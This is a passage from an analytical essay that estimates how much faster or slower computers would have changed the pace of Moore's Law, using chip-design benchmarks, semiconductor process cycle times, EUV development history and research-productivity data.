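The biggest gain came from reusing finished blocks. A company can copy a block without a faster computer, although engineers still have to check that the blocks work together. Better software and modelling contributed a factor of five in fourteen years. The factors multiply to 150, somewhat more than the ratio of 115 in the 2009 cost comparison, which suggests that the published cost does not follow the table exactly.

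The same table also provides a removal test of exactly ten years. With the methods of 1999, engineers in 2009 would have designed 56,000 gates a year instead of 1.2 million, and the $15.7 million chip would have cost about $336 million to design. If they had lost the software and modelling but kept the newer ways of reusing and repeating blocks, it would have cost about $57 million. Both versions of the test greatly increase the cost of design without making anyone's computer slower.

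The model leaves out faster computers, so it can't show how much they contributed. Under its assumptions, an engineer using the methods of 1990 would still have designed only 4,000 gates a year on a computer from 2009. It also attributes entirely to software advances that may have been possible only on newer computers. For example, a layout program for 30 million gates would be of little use on a computer that could not hold the design in memory.

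Kahng and colleagues measured software progress more directly. They ran four versions of a leading placement-and-routing program, released between 2010 and 2015, on the same three small designs. On a 45-nanometre process, the layouts from the oldest version had 13 percent more wire and used 9 percent more power than those from the newest. The oldest version also took 31 percent longer to run, but the second-oldest was slower still, so speed did not improve steadily. The newest version needed the most memory.

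The two older versions failed on a 28-nanometre process, where each broke the manufacturer's layout rules more than 5,000 times on the one design that the researchers compared across processes. A faster computer would probably not have helped, because the programs seem to have lacked adequate methods to handle the new process's problems. This matters for the two thought experiments because new hardware running old software could be nearly useless for designing a new generation of chips.

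Faster machines brought larger gains in speed over a similar period. Nallapa and colleagues found that servers with Intel's newest processors in 2009 ran simulations up to 13 times as fast as servers with single-core processors, and mask correction up to 11 times as fast. Part of the speedup came from additional cores. The measurements come from Intel, which sells the processors, and involve different programs from those Kahng and colleagues tested, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that machines did most to shorten the calculations, while software and reuse did most to reduce the human work.

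### Could machines from 1998 have designed the chips of 2008?

One of Yudkowsky's critics claimed that nobody could simulate a modern research chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would combine many old machines at little cost. He was right that much of the work can be divided, since separate simulations can run on separate machines. Nallapa and colleagues report that 70 percent of Intel's design servers ran batch jobs, which wait in a queue until a machine is free.

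He was probably wrong about the cost. If the old machines were 100 times weaker, Intel would have needed 6.4 million of them to replace its 64,000 servers. They would have drawn 1.9 gigawatts at 300 watts each, which is about what Intel's servers used in its tests from 2006. That is 14 times the capacity of all Intel's data centres in 2025. If computing took up 5 percent of the research budget and research took up 17 percent of sales, a computing bill 100 times larger would have come to about 85 percent of sales. Intel could not have afforded the same amount of computing and would have had to manage with less.

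Some jobs would also have been hard to divide. About 5 percent of Intel's design servers in 2009 had between 128 gigabytes and a terabyte of memory, for programs that need a large part of the design in one machine's memory. In 2001 ITRS had already reported that the largest designs exceeded the data limits of commercial design software, which made it difficult or impossible to simulate some manufacturing faults on a whole chip. Engineers had to divide the design into parts or test real silicon, and testing silicon added manufacturing time to every round of corrections.

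Intel could have used much less computing by running fewer simulations. If its machines had been 100 times slower, a design team with the same number of them could have run about 1,000 simulations a week instead of 100,000. The most useful 1,000 would have found far more than a hundredth of the errors, and on a chip with many identical cores, engineers need to check only one core and the connections thoroughly. But each serious error they missed could have required another set of masks and several more months. One such extra round would delay a product by more than Yudkowsky's one month.

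Verification remains difficult even with modern machines. In the Wilson Research Group's 2024 survey of chip projects, only 14 percent had a first version fit for production, and 75 percent finished late. These results suggest that design teams could still use more checking of any kind, including more simulation if it were faster. They do not show that computing is the limiting resource, because people also have to write the tests and find the cause of each failure. In 2001, according to ITRS, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers.

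Mask correction is harder to cut back than simulation. A design team can run fewer simulations and accept the risk, but a chip's finest layers will not print properly without correction. If computing took all of the ten days that Intel needed for its first 45-nanometre tape-out, the same work on an equal number of machines 100 times slower would have taken 1,000 days. Engineers could have shortened this with cruder corrections and more repetitive layouts, but these usually require wider spacing between shapes, so fewer transistors fit in the same area. Mask correction is therefore an exception to Harris's cautious assumption that faster computers do nothing for manufacturing, and it affects the transistor count.

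## Whether serial speed limits chip research

A company with slow machines can compensate by buying more of them, but only if its programs can divide the work. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Jed Harris wrote that Intel could not in general substitute more processors for faster ones. He said that programs that run well on many processors are hard to write and harder to change, and that few people could do such work.

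If Harris was right, serial speed could be the limiting resource in chip research. By 2008 serial speeds had levelled off, and Intel was adding cores instead. Yudkowsky asked Harris whether Moore's Law should therefore slow down, either then or within five to ten years.

### Harris's answer and an objection

Harris did not expect a general slowdown. He wrote that programmers had gradually learned to use many cores at once. On well-structured calculations, a program's speed could increase almost in proportion to the number of cores, up to dozens of cores and in many cases hundreds. Chips would not have that many cores for some time, so he assumed Intel could turn extra cores into extra speed for about ten years. He thought programmers could divide simulation programs with a settled structure among cores quite effectively and keep them up to date as requirements changed.

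Harris expected the damage to come from delays to major new ways of simulating chips and to designs that broke with Intel's habits. Every simulation program makes assumptions about the chips it will simulate, and replacing a basic assumption is difficult. Parallel code makes it harder, though Harris thought this extra difficulty had been slowly shrinking. He could not list past examples, because such changes were rare and hard to classify. This part of his answer is almost impossible to check, since nobody can count the methods that engineers would have developed on faster machines.

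Another commenter thought it plausible that serial speed limited Intel but could not reconcile this with a steady doubling time. If software could not use the additional cores, Moore's Law should fail, and if it could, Intel should be able to buy more machines and progress faster than Moore's Law predicts. The doubling time would stay the same only if parallel software improved just fast enough to make up for the missing serial speed, and the commenter saw "an implausibly small window" for that.

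The coincidence is less surprising if chip makers work towards a date. A company that plans its chips years ahead may buy machines and rewrite programs until its simulations finish on time, then stop because finishing earlier would earn it little. Parallel software would then improve about as fast as the schedule required. It also had plenty of room to improve. According to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), programmers used to write applications that were too slow on existing machines because they expected the next generation to run them fast enough. While that worked, they had little reason to go to the trouble of writing parallel code.

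But if, as this explanation implies, Intel could have divided its simulations earlier and chose not to, its schedule was holding back progress more than its computers were. Intel would still have needed more computing for every generation, but could have obtained it when needed.

### What happened when clock speeds stalled

The end of rising clock speeds took the industry by surprise, which makes it useful as an experiment. According to *RISC daddy conjures Moore's Lawless parallel universe*, a report on a talk by the computer scientist David Patterson, the industry still expected in 2005 that chips would run well above 20 gigahertz by 2013. A later forecast was 5 gigahertz by 2007, then a rise towards 8. Intel's processors stayed at around 3. A chart from the National Research Council (2011), with projections to 2020, shows the gap between expected and actual processor performance widening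 from about 5-fold to 15-fold and then 75-fold.

Engineers therefore had much slower processors than if the old trend had continued. The table compares the periods before and after the break, using Kenneth Flamm's figures for Intel's desktop processors and for the arrival of new manufacturing nodes. His speed figures mainly reflect the performance of one core.

| | 1995–2004 | From 2005 |
|---|---|---|
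| Growth in processor speed | About 46% a year | About 17% a year, to 2016 |
| Time for speed to double | 1.8 years | 4.4 years |
| Time between nodes, each nominally doubling density | About 2 years | About 2 years, until 2014 |

According to *The Curve of Capability*, each doubling of the transistor count also doubles the computing needed to design the next generation. If serial speed had been the limit, so that only serial speed counted as computing, we could work out from this what should have happened after 2004.

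1. Let *S* be the transistor count and *C* the serial speed, both set to 1 in 2004. The growth rate of *S* is proportional to *C/S*, because faster machines help and larger designs need more work.
2. A two-year doubling in 2004 means that the growth rate starts at 0.347 a year, so *dS/dt = 0.347 × C*.
3. Serial speed then grows by 17 percent a year, so *C = 1.17^t*.
4. Adding up the growth gives *S = 1 + 2.21 × (1.17^t − 1)*.

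After ten years, the transistor count should have risen about 9-fold, and its doubling time should have lengthened to 3.9 years. The doubling time would eventually have reached 4.4 years, the same as for serial speed. But in those ten years Intel moved from its 90-nanometre process to its 14-nanometre process, through five new nodes that nominally multiplied density by 32. So this simple version of the hypothesis underestimates the growth by more than a factor of three.

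Intel slowed down after 2014, but serial speed is an unlikely reason. Its Taiwanese competitor TSMC could buy only the same kinds of processors, yet it later introduced new manufacturing processes faster than Intel did.

The result is less damaging to Harris's own claim, which was about chip design. Density depends on process development, where he had cautiously assumed that computers made no difference. If his claim was right, a shortage of serial speed should have made design cycles longer, but there is little sign of this either. Under its tick-tock scheme, Intel brought out a new processor design roughly every two years for about a decade after the break.

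But manufacturers had also switched to putting several identical cores on each chip, which left engineers with less to design and check. They had to switch because of heat rather than a shortage of computing power, but the switch still slowed the growth in design work at about the time serial speed stalled.

Research spending is another possible confounder. According to its annual accounts, Intel spent about $5 billion on research and development in 2005 and about $12 billion in 2015. If research speeds up in proportion to spending, that increase could have offset a slowdown in the doubling time from two years to four. However, the budget had already roughly quadrupled since 1995, from $1.3 billion. Spending could hide the effect of the break only if it began to grow faster around that time, but Intel's spending grew more slowly after 2005 than before.

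Parallel software is harder to rule out, because programmers improved it partly in response to the break. Intel also bought many more servers. Serial speed may therefore have mattered a great deal in 2004, and engineers may have found a substitute within a few years. This makes little difference to Yudkowsky's tests, because he let Intel adapt its methods. An input that a company can replace so quickly is not a lasting limit on its progress, even if replacing it takes a lot of work.

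### How much faster a 2018 computer was

The upgrade test assumed that computers from 2018 would be about 100 times as powerful as those of 2008. We can now check this, and the answer depends on whether a program can use many cores.

Intel's *High Performance Servers* reports tests on more than 500 workloads from its own chip design. A server with a 2014 processor model completed them up to 15 times as fast as one with a 2006 model. Assuming both servers had two processors, the newer one had 28 cores and the older one had four. The sevenfold increase in cores accounts for most of the gain, leaving a speedup of about 2.1 times per core over eight years, or about 10 percent a year. The 15-fold speedup was the best result, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

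A core that gets 10 percent faster each year is 2.6 times as fast after ten years. At Flamm's rate for desktop processors, 17 percent a year, it would be 4.8 times as fast. Among the server processors that Intel (2024) lists, the largest had four cores in 2006–2008 and 28 in 2017–2020. With seven times as many cores, each of them faster, a server would be 18 to 34 times as powerful if the software kept every core busy. This ignores the price, and a 28-core processor was expensive.

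By contrast, a single core became about 15 times as fast between the end of 1998 and the end of 2008, by Flamm's figures. Speed grew by 58 percent a year for the first two years, 33 percent a year for the next four and 17 percent a year for the last four. For work that has to run on one core, the removal test therefore involves a much larger change in speed than the upgrade test. The next table applies these factors to an eighteen-month doubling. It assumes that engineers spend a fixed share of each project waiting for jobs that can't be divided, and that they don't change their methods.

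| Share of the time spent waiting | With computers from 2018 | With computers from 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.3–17.4 months | 2.5 years |
| 20% | 15.2–15.8 months | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 10.9–12.5 months | 12 years |

The first row would have been nine years instead of two and a half if the machines had been 100 times slower. The upgrade test changes less, because a processor three to five times as fast already removes most of the waiting. The upgrade would save the one month that Yudkowsky expected only if engineers had been spending 7 to 9 percent of a project waiting, compared with 5 to 6 percent if the new machines were 100 times as fast.

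Considering serial speed weakens Harris's answer more. He thought computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times shorter. If the work depended on serial speed, the cycles could have become at most about five times shorter, even if the engineers needed no time. Perfectly divisible work could have run up to 34 times faster.

### Which design jobs still wait for one core

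Intel still tests servers on its own design work before buying them. For its 2024 report, Intel compared processors of the same generation, including one with a few fast cores and one with twice as many slower cores. Each server had two processors.

| Job | 32 cores at 3.6 GHz | 64 cores at 2.8 GHz | Gain from more cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic simulation | 59 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.75 times |
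| Large check of the layout rules | 2 h 41 min | 1 h 36 min | 1.67 times |
| Timing analysis | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 33 min | 1.04 times |
| Analysis of noise in the power supply | 5 h 10 min | 5 h 7 min | 1.01 times |

Simulation benefits from more cores because engineers have many separate cases to run. In the test, each core had its own job, so twice as many cores finished the batch sooner, although no single simulation became faster. The layout check is one large job that the software can spread over all the cores. The timing program can use no more than 32 threads (separate sequences of instructions that run at the same time), so it could not use half of the larger server's cores. The noise analysis ran as a single job and gained almost nothing.

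Intel states that design jobs "rarely scale beyond 32 threads". Harris had hoped for almost proportional speedups on hundreds of cores, which seems too optimistic for single jobs. One reason is that the part of a program that must run in order limits the speedup, even if that part is small. If a tenth of a program cannot be divided among cores, 100 cores make it only 9.2 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

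Intel therefore recommends the processor with more cores for large batches of simulations, and the one with the higher clock rate for jobs on a project's critical path, meaning those that delay everything after them. The processor with the higher clock rate is up to 1.14 times as fast per core in simulation, but a server that uses it completes 43 percent fewer simulations in total. Giving up that much capacity for a gain of at most 14 percent suggests that some engineers do wait for individual jobs to finish.

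Software licences, which Intel also mentions, are another possible explanation for the preference. If a company pays to run a limited number of copies at once, a faster core frees each copy sooner for the next job. This would make fast cores worth buying even if no engineer were waiting for the results.

Serial speed has continued to improve somewhat. Intel measured per-core speedups of 1.20 times in simulation, 1.29 times in timing analysis and 1.47 times in noise analysis across three generations of 16-core server processors, the last from 2023. The next generation relied more on additional cores. Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance and Throughput* reports that a 60-core Intel processor completed design work up to 1.27 times as fast as a 48-core predecessor that used the same power. The 25% increase in cores could alone explain almost all of that gain.

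Mask correction, unlike noise analysis, is easy to divide into parallel work. The blur in printing extends only a short distance, so software can cut a layout into many small areas and correct them largely independently. In 2023 the chip maker Nvidia announced cuLitho, a software library that moves these calculations to graphics processors, which have thousands of simple cores that are individually slow. Nvidia claimed that cuLitho made the work about 40 times as fast, and that 500 of its systems could replace 40,000 systems with ordinary processors. A year later Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting cuLitho into production.

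These claims come from Nvidia, which sells the processors, and comparing 500 systems with 40,000 is a poor guide to cost because each of Nvidia's systems contains eight expensive graphics processors. Still, TSMC's adoption suggests that the gain was useful in practice. It came from replacing the software as well as the machines, about fifteen years after Harris warned that such changes would be slow. If Intel's engineers had received graphics processors from 2018 in sealed boxes, they would first have had to work out for themselves how to write programs of this kind.

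## Whether experiments, factories and money set the pace

Phil Goetz argued in 2008 that chip makers mostly wait until they can manufacture reliably at the next smaller size. If he was right, something other than computing must cause most of that wait, perhaps slow experiments, printing machines that aren't ready, the cost of factories or a schedule the whole industry shares.

### One round of experiments

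Process engineers learn largely by making wafers and finding out what went wrong. A full round has five steps.

1. The engineers choose a change, such as a thinner layer or a different mixture of gases, often with the help of a simulation.
2. If the change alters the pattern, a mask shop makes new masks. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, this took between 7 and 13 days on average in recent generations.
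3. A batch of wafers, typically 25, goes through anywhere from 600 to more than 1,000 steps, in which machines add, print, etch and clean layers of material.
4. A laboratory examines the result with electron microscopes and electrical tests.
5. The engineers compare the measurements with their target and choose the next change.

The third step takes by far the longest. A factory needs 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer, and newer processes have more layers. The table uses Semiconductor Engineering's estimates for manufacturing without extreme-ultraviolet light. Its last column adds the time for new masks and an assumed week for measurement and analysis.

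| Process | Mask layers | Days in the factory | Successive rounds in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | About 40 | 13 |
| 14 and 10 nm | 60 | About 60 | 9–10 |
| 7 nm | 80–85 | 80–85 | 7 |

Engineers run many batches at once and start work on a process years before it enters production, so the total number of experiments is much larger. But they can't use next month's results from one batch to plan another that is already in the factory.

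Wafers spend most of these weeks waiting for a machine. In the simplest model of a queue, a machine that is busy half the time makes each job wait, on average, as long as the job itself takes. At 90 percent use, the wait is nine times as long as the job. One commenter on the article wrote that a good factory usually aims to finish wafers in two to three times the theoretical minimum time. On that basis, a 60-day run could take 20 to 30 days if machines were always free. A company can move urgent test wafers to the front of the queue or buy spare machines, so the length of an experiment depends partly on money.

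Engineers can test a single step much faster. Slides from Lam Research, which makes etching machines, put a real test of one etching recipe at half a day and $1,000. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers typically try about a hundred combinations of settings for one process, which would take about fifty days if run one after another. Separate teams can develop different steps at the same time, but they still need full runs to find out whether the steps work together, and these runs take up much of the development time.

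Laboratory analysis can also cause delays. Chip History Center's *Faster learning cycles* describes companies that centralised or outsourced their analysis to save money. Their engineers used to get answers within a day but then had to wait one to two weeks. Since much of the work is serial, this could add 13 days to every round. This is one observer's account, but faster computers would not have shortened the delay it describes.

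### What simulation can replace

In the same slides, Lam Research says a simulated etching test costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes. Simulation can also cover a whole process. A promotional article published by the industry association SEMI claims that engineers can run the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months.

Two surveys asked engineers how much time this saves in practice. The first, held in Japan in 2002, estimated that it cut development time by 26 percent and test batches by 30 percent. ITRS's 2007 edition explains that these are averages over the most impressive successes, as judged by more than 70 engineers and managers who did not build the models. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2009) reports the second survey, which collected more than 130 questionnaires from users in 2008. They estimated that simulation had cut development time by about 32 percent,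 again in successful cases. The effect on a whole generation is probably smaller, but even half the reported saving would contradict Harris's cautious assumption that computing does nothing for process development.

The main obstacle to replacing more experiments with simulations is that simulations depend on experiments. ITRS reports that many physical effects interact in most manufacturing steps, so engineers have to separate them with carefully chosen tests before a model can predict anything new. They also have to recalibrate their models for the new materials and conditions in each generation. Faster computers would help with some calculations, such as the effect of random variation among transistors, which takes a prohibitive number of trials. But they would not supply missing measurements of chemical reaction rates.

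Kanarik and colleagues tested whether better algorithms could make up for scarce data. They built a game in which players had to find a recipe, or set of settings, for etching a deep, narrow hole in a simulated wafer. Each recipe they tried cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Three algorithms with no training made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 beat that engineer. But when the engineer did the early work and the best algorithm took over at the right moment, the median cost fell to $52,000.

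The algorithms lost because they wasted experiments in unpromising regions, and faster computers would have done little to prevent that. One algorithm used a simplified model to save computing time, so it might have played somewhat better on a faster machine. The combined strategy's result is more encouraging, but it concerns one manufacturing step in a game, and finding one recipe at lower cost doesn't shorten a full run through the factory.

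A lack of money also limits simulation. The 2009 ITRS called the shortage of research funds even more severe than the technical difficulties, and the 2011 edition repeated this. Both editions postponed several goals because of the shortage.

### Thirty-five years for one machine

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) prints circuits using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. The shorter wavelength produces finer lines, so one exposure can replace three or four at the 7-nanometre node, as Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world* explains.

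Researchers knew early that EUV could print fine enough patterns. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented the first images, which resolved details of four micrometres, to an audience he remembered as highly sceptical. According to *EUV Lithography*, a team at AT&T printed 50-nanometre patterns in 1990, far finer than any factory then needed. Both groups took their light from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. EUV entered volume production only in 2019, after about 35 years of development.

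Much of the delay came from the search for a light source suitable for a factory. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, eventually used a powerful laser to turn droplets of tin into a glowing plasma. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV*, an ASML manager said that people had first tried water, which gave too little energy. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* dates an unstable 30-watt source to 2007, but sustaining power in a working machine was harder. Nanowerk reported in April 2014 that sources still produced only 10 to 15 watts and that a test machine at TSMC had broken down. Volume production needed at least 100 watts, and the goal was 250.

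The shortage of light made the machines too slow to pay for themselves. In *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, an interview published by the laser supplier TRUMPF, ASML said its customers' main requirement was 125 wafers an hour. If 250 watts is enough for that and speed is proportional to power, a machine with a 10- to 15-watt source would print only five to eight wafers an hour. ASML bought Cymer, which made the light sources, in 2012 to speed up the work. It demonstrated a way to reach 250 watts in 2014 and met its customers' requirements in 2016.

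Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult* says delays with the light source postponed EUV from one node to the next. It also lists problems with the machines' reliability and cost and with random printing errors, while masks and resists, the light-sensitive coatings on the wafer, were improving. The random errors are connected with the source because an EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre photon, so the same amount of energy arrives in fewer photons, which land unevenly. Using more light evens this out, but each wafer then takes longer.

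Better computers probably helped with the optics and the plasma, though none of these accounts says how much. Engineers also had to build and run a source to find out whether it would last for weeks without failing. Early scepticism slowed the work too. ASML's *Making EUV* recalls that electron and ion beams seemed viable alternatives, so backing EUV was risky.

Chip makers kept shrinking transistors while they waited for EUV machines. They used 193-nanometre light and several masks to print a single layer, which added steps to every experiment. An ASML manager estimated that EUV could cut at least a month from the time needed to make a 7-nanometre wafer. ASML had an interest in that figure, but the lack of EUV clearly made experiments slower.

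### Who pays for the next factory

*Slowing Moore's Law* gives the cost of a chip factory as about $1.5 billion in 1998, $5 billion in 2010 and an estimated $10–12 billion for a 7-nanometre factory in 2017. The factories differ in size, but these figures imply that the cost doubled about every seven years, before adjusting for inflation. That is slower than the doubling every four years predicted by a rule named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. Process development is now comparably expensive, at almost $10 billion per node according to TechInsights' *Cost, Cycle Time, and Carbon-Aware TCAD Development of New Technologies* (2025).

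Companies have a reason not to hurry, because they need to recover this money. Suppose that a factory costs $10 billion and processes 50,000 wafers a month. To recover that cost in four years, it must earn about $4,200 per wafer beyond running expenses. If a newer process makes it uncompetitive after two years, it must earn about $8,300 per wafer. Companies can reduce this burden by reusing machines and selling older chips for many years, but a faster succession of nodes still requires more sales per year. Many companies gave up making the most advanced chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a count of 20 manufacturers at the 130-nanometre node and only five at 22 and 20 nanometres.

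Building a factory takes about as long as a traditional chip generation. When Samsung broke ground on an EUV production line in early 2018, it planned to finish the building in the second half of 2019 and begin production in 2020. Companies therefore have to commit money before they know the new process works. They can also build too early. Intel began a large factory in Arizona, Fab 42, in 2011 and halted the project in January 2014, after sales of personal computers fell. It resumed work in 2017 and began production there in 2020, so weak demand delayed the factory by several years.

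The chip industry now seems limited more by supply than by demand. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes advanced processors as scarce. It points to the few places that supply the chips and the equipment to make them, and to shortages of grid capacity for data centres. It is a broad survey without its own measurements of chip supply. It also concerns how many chips the industry can produce and run, while Moore's Law concerns how many transistors fit on each chip. Strong demand can help increase the number of transistors per chip even while chips are scarce, because it funds research and new factories.

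### A shared schedule

A new node needs printing machines, resists, masks, materials and design software at the same time, so whichever comes last determines the date. If better computers let a resist maker finish a year early, it would have few customers until the rest was ready. The industry's joint road map coordinated these dates. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* argues that the published pace also restrained companies that wanted to go faster, because their suppliers and customers followed the same timetable. Going too fast risked technical failure, while going too slowly would not have stimulated enough demand to pay for the next round.

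Such a schedule could help explain why the doublings were so regular. But the people who wrote it chose dates they thought the industry could meet, so it partly reflects the limits on experiments, equipment and money. The postponed simulation goals are evidence that it could not remove those limits. Being early did become an advantage later. TSMC reached the 7-nanometre node ahead of Intel's comparable process, and AMD used it from 2019 to take customers from Intel.

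### Why Intel's 10-nanometre process was late

Intel began volume production of its 14-nanometre process in 2014 and would normally have followed with a 10-nanometre process in 2016. In July 2015 it postponed the new process to the second half of 2017. In April 2018, after shipping a few chips, it postponed volume production again, to 2019. Intel has not published a detailed account of what failed, so any diagnosis relies on its executives' statements and a comparison with TSMC.

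Lack of money is an unlikely cause, since Intel spent more than $13 billion on research and development in 2018. Demand wasn't weak either. Intel couldn't make enough 14-nanometre chips for its customers that year. TSMC could buy the same computers, and in 2018 it started volume production of a process with similar density. It did so without EUV, so the lack of EUV machines cannot be the whole explanation.

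Intel had chosen a harder target. It wanted to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, where a normal node doubles the number, and its tightest wires were closer together than TSMC's. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, blamed the growing number of exposures each layer needed. His successor, Bob Swan, said in 2019 that the company had set too aggressive a goal just as the work was getting harder. Intel did not know how to manufacture this combination of features with few enough defects. At 76 days per round, the three-year delay left time for only about 14 successive rounds of full experiments.

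A sufficiently accurate simulation might have warned Intel before it committed itself, saving years, but faster processors alone would probably not have made one possible. The simulation would also have needed data about defects and materials that Intel was still collecting from its wafers.

### If computing took no time

If every calculation at chip makers and their suppliers finished instantly, while software, physical models and staff stayed the same, how much shorter would a two-year chip generation become? A rough estimate needs three assumptions.

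- Process development sets the date, and chip designs are ready in time.
- A round of experiments takes 76 days, as at the 14- and 10-nanometre nodes. Engineers spend about four of these days, or 5 percent, waiting for simulations, mask data and analysis. The four days are a guess.
- Simulation already saves 32 percent of development time, as in the 2008 survey. With instant results, engineers could replace some further experiments. ITRS's 2007 edition put the potential saving in development costs at 40 percent, and the same percentage can serve as a guess for time.

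If simulation saves 40 percent of the time instead of 32, the work takes 60 percent of its original time instead of 68. That is 12 percent less time than it takes now. The last row of the table is based on the much more optimistic assumption that engineers could cut another 32 percent from the remaining time.

| What instant computing does | Length of a generation | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the waiting only | 22.8 months | 1.2 months |
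| Also raises the saving from simulation to 40 percent | 20.1 months | 3.9 months |
| Removes the waiting and a further 32 percent of the work | 15.5 months | 8.5 months |

The first two rows seem the most plausible, so the saving is about one to four months, or roughly one to three months for an eighteen-month doubling. Yudkowsky's estimate of one month in the upgrade test is at the low end but reasonable, since machines 100 times as fast would already remove almost all the waiting.

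In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, a post on a personal blog, Chen (2026) expects far more. He thinks development cycles could fall to a third of their present length even with flat research spending. A two-year generation would then take eight months, enough for about three full rounds of experiments. His example is design problems that used to take weeks or months to fix and now take days, but engineers don't have to wait for wafers to fix those.

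The same survey gives a rough upper limit on how much weaker process simulation would slow progress in the removal test. If simulation had cut all development time by 32 percent, doing without it would lengthen an eighteen-month doubling to about 26 months. Using computers from 1998 would cause a smaller slowdown, because engineers were already simulating processes then, though slower mask correction would add to the delay. Yudkowsky's figure of nineteen months looks too low unless Intel could have adapted very well.

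The industry's schedule could also cancel out the time saved in the upgrade test. A company that unexpectedly finished its process four months early might have no factory ready for it. If the improvement lasted, companies could order machines and start construction sooner, and the industry's schedule could move forward. A one-time jump to better computers would therefore speed up Moore's Law less than a permanent lead of the same size.

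## What the record of chip progress can show

Nobody has run Yudkowsky's tests, but transistor counts have a fifty-year record, and engineers' computers improved throughout it. People often draw conclusions from the shape of that record. For example, a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, rules out faster-than-exponential growth in machine intelligence, then uses Moore's Law as the best historical analogy for fast exponential growth. Even if chip progress has not accelerated, that would show that any feedback loop in it is weak only if everything else that affects progress had stayed the same, and the amount of research changed.

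### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains the five-step calculation.

1. The economists add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment from around the world. They include early leaders such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would make the later increase look too large. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the total in 1971.
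2. Companies such as IBM and Samsung also do other research. The economists use the share of each company's patents that concern semiconductors to estimate how much of its spending counts.
3. They divide the spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, which they call research effort.
4. They assume that the transistor count doubled every two years throughout. They express this as growth of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which equals a rise of 41 percent from one year to the next.
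5. They divide the growth rate by research effort to get research productivity.

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chips kept improving at the same rate, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 percent a year. The blog Nintil points out that the economists assume the usual progress and calculate how much research it took. If Moore's Law slowed towards the end of the period, research productivity fell even further.

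The result depends on which spending counts as chip research. The last column of the table shows the annual fall in research productivity divided by the 35 percent growth rate. This ratio is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the transistor count, at constant research effort.

| Spending counted | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Fall per year | Elasticity of the growth rate |
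|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18 | 6.8% | −0.19 |
| Only the share of each company's research that its semiconductor patents suggest | 8 | 4.8% | −0.14 |
| Broad count, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer companies | 26 | 7.6% | −0.22 |
| Intel alone | 347 | 13.6% | −0.39 |

The figure for Intel is a poor guide to the industry because it mostly reflects a small new company growing into a very large one. The other estimates all show a large decline, though its size varies by a factor of three. Bloom and colleagues also calculated the decline assuming that researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number raises the growth rate by only about 68 percent. Under that assumption, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year.

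Harder problems are the obvious explanation for the decline, but there are others. Companies may have spent more on protecting their market position, or governments may have cut the basic research that companies build on. Some companies may have become worse at research, as Intel perhaps did with its delayed 10-nanometre process. Below, "rising difficulty" therefore means everything that made a given amount of research less effective as chips advanced.

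### Progress at constant effort

These figures make it possible to estimate what would have happened if the industry had kept its research effort at the level of 1971.

1. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistor count by about 3 million. Research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period. Dividing the logarithm of 18 by the logarithm of 3 million gives 0.194, so each one percent rise in the transistor count lowered the growth rate by 0.194 percent at constant effort.
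2. Let *S* be the transistor count, set to 1 in 1971. At constant effort, *dS/dt = 0.347 × S^0.806*, where 0.347 is the growth rate that gives a two-year doubling.
3. The solution is *S = (1 + 0.0672t)^5.15*, with *t* in years.
4. After 43 years, *S* is about 1,100, and the doubling time has lengthened from two years to 7.8.

The real industry multiplied its transistor counts by 1,100 in about twenty years. If its effort had stayed constant, its chips in 2014 would have been only as advanced as the ones it actually had around 1991.

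The engineers in this calculation still design every chip on computers that contain earlier ones, so better chips still help chip research. But that help did not fully offset the rising difficulty of improving chips, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration was not met. Progress could not stay exponential without more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues took their low elasticity for traditional industries from the published version of this research. The method used here gives an elasticity of the rate of improvement of about 0.8 for chips and about −2.4 for the American economy as a whole, so chips are much closer to the threshold of 1.

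### Two forces behind one number

In the earlier equation for chip progress, −0.194 is *a − b*, where *a* is the help from better computers and *b* is the rising difficulty. The table shows three very different industries that would all have produced the same transistor counts with the same research effort. Its last column shows what would happen to an eighteen-month doubling in the upgrade test.

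| Help from computers, *a* | Computers raised the pace by a factor of | Rising difficulty, *b* | Difficulty lowered the pace by a factor of | Doubling time in the upgrade test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.2 | 0.21 | 22 | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 1,700 | 0.69 | 31,000 | 1.8 months |
| 1 | 3 million | 1.19 | 53 million | 5 days |

In each row, the difficulty factor is 18 times the computing factor, and any pair of factors with that ratio fits the data. The first row is Yudkowsky's estimate, and the second is the upgrade answer he called far wrong.

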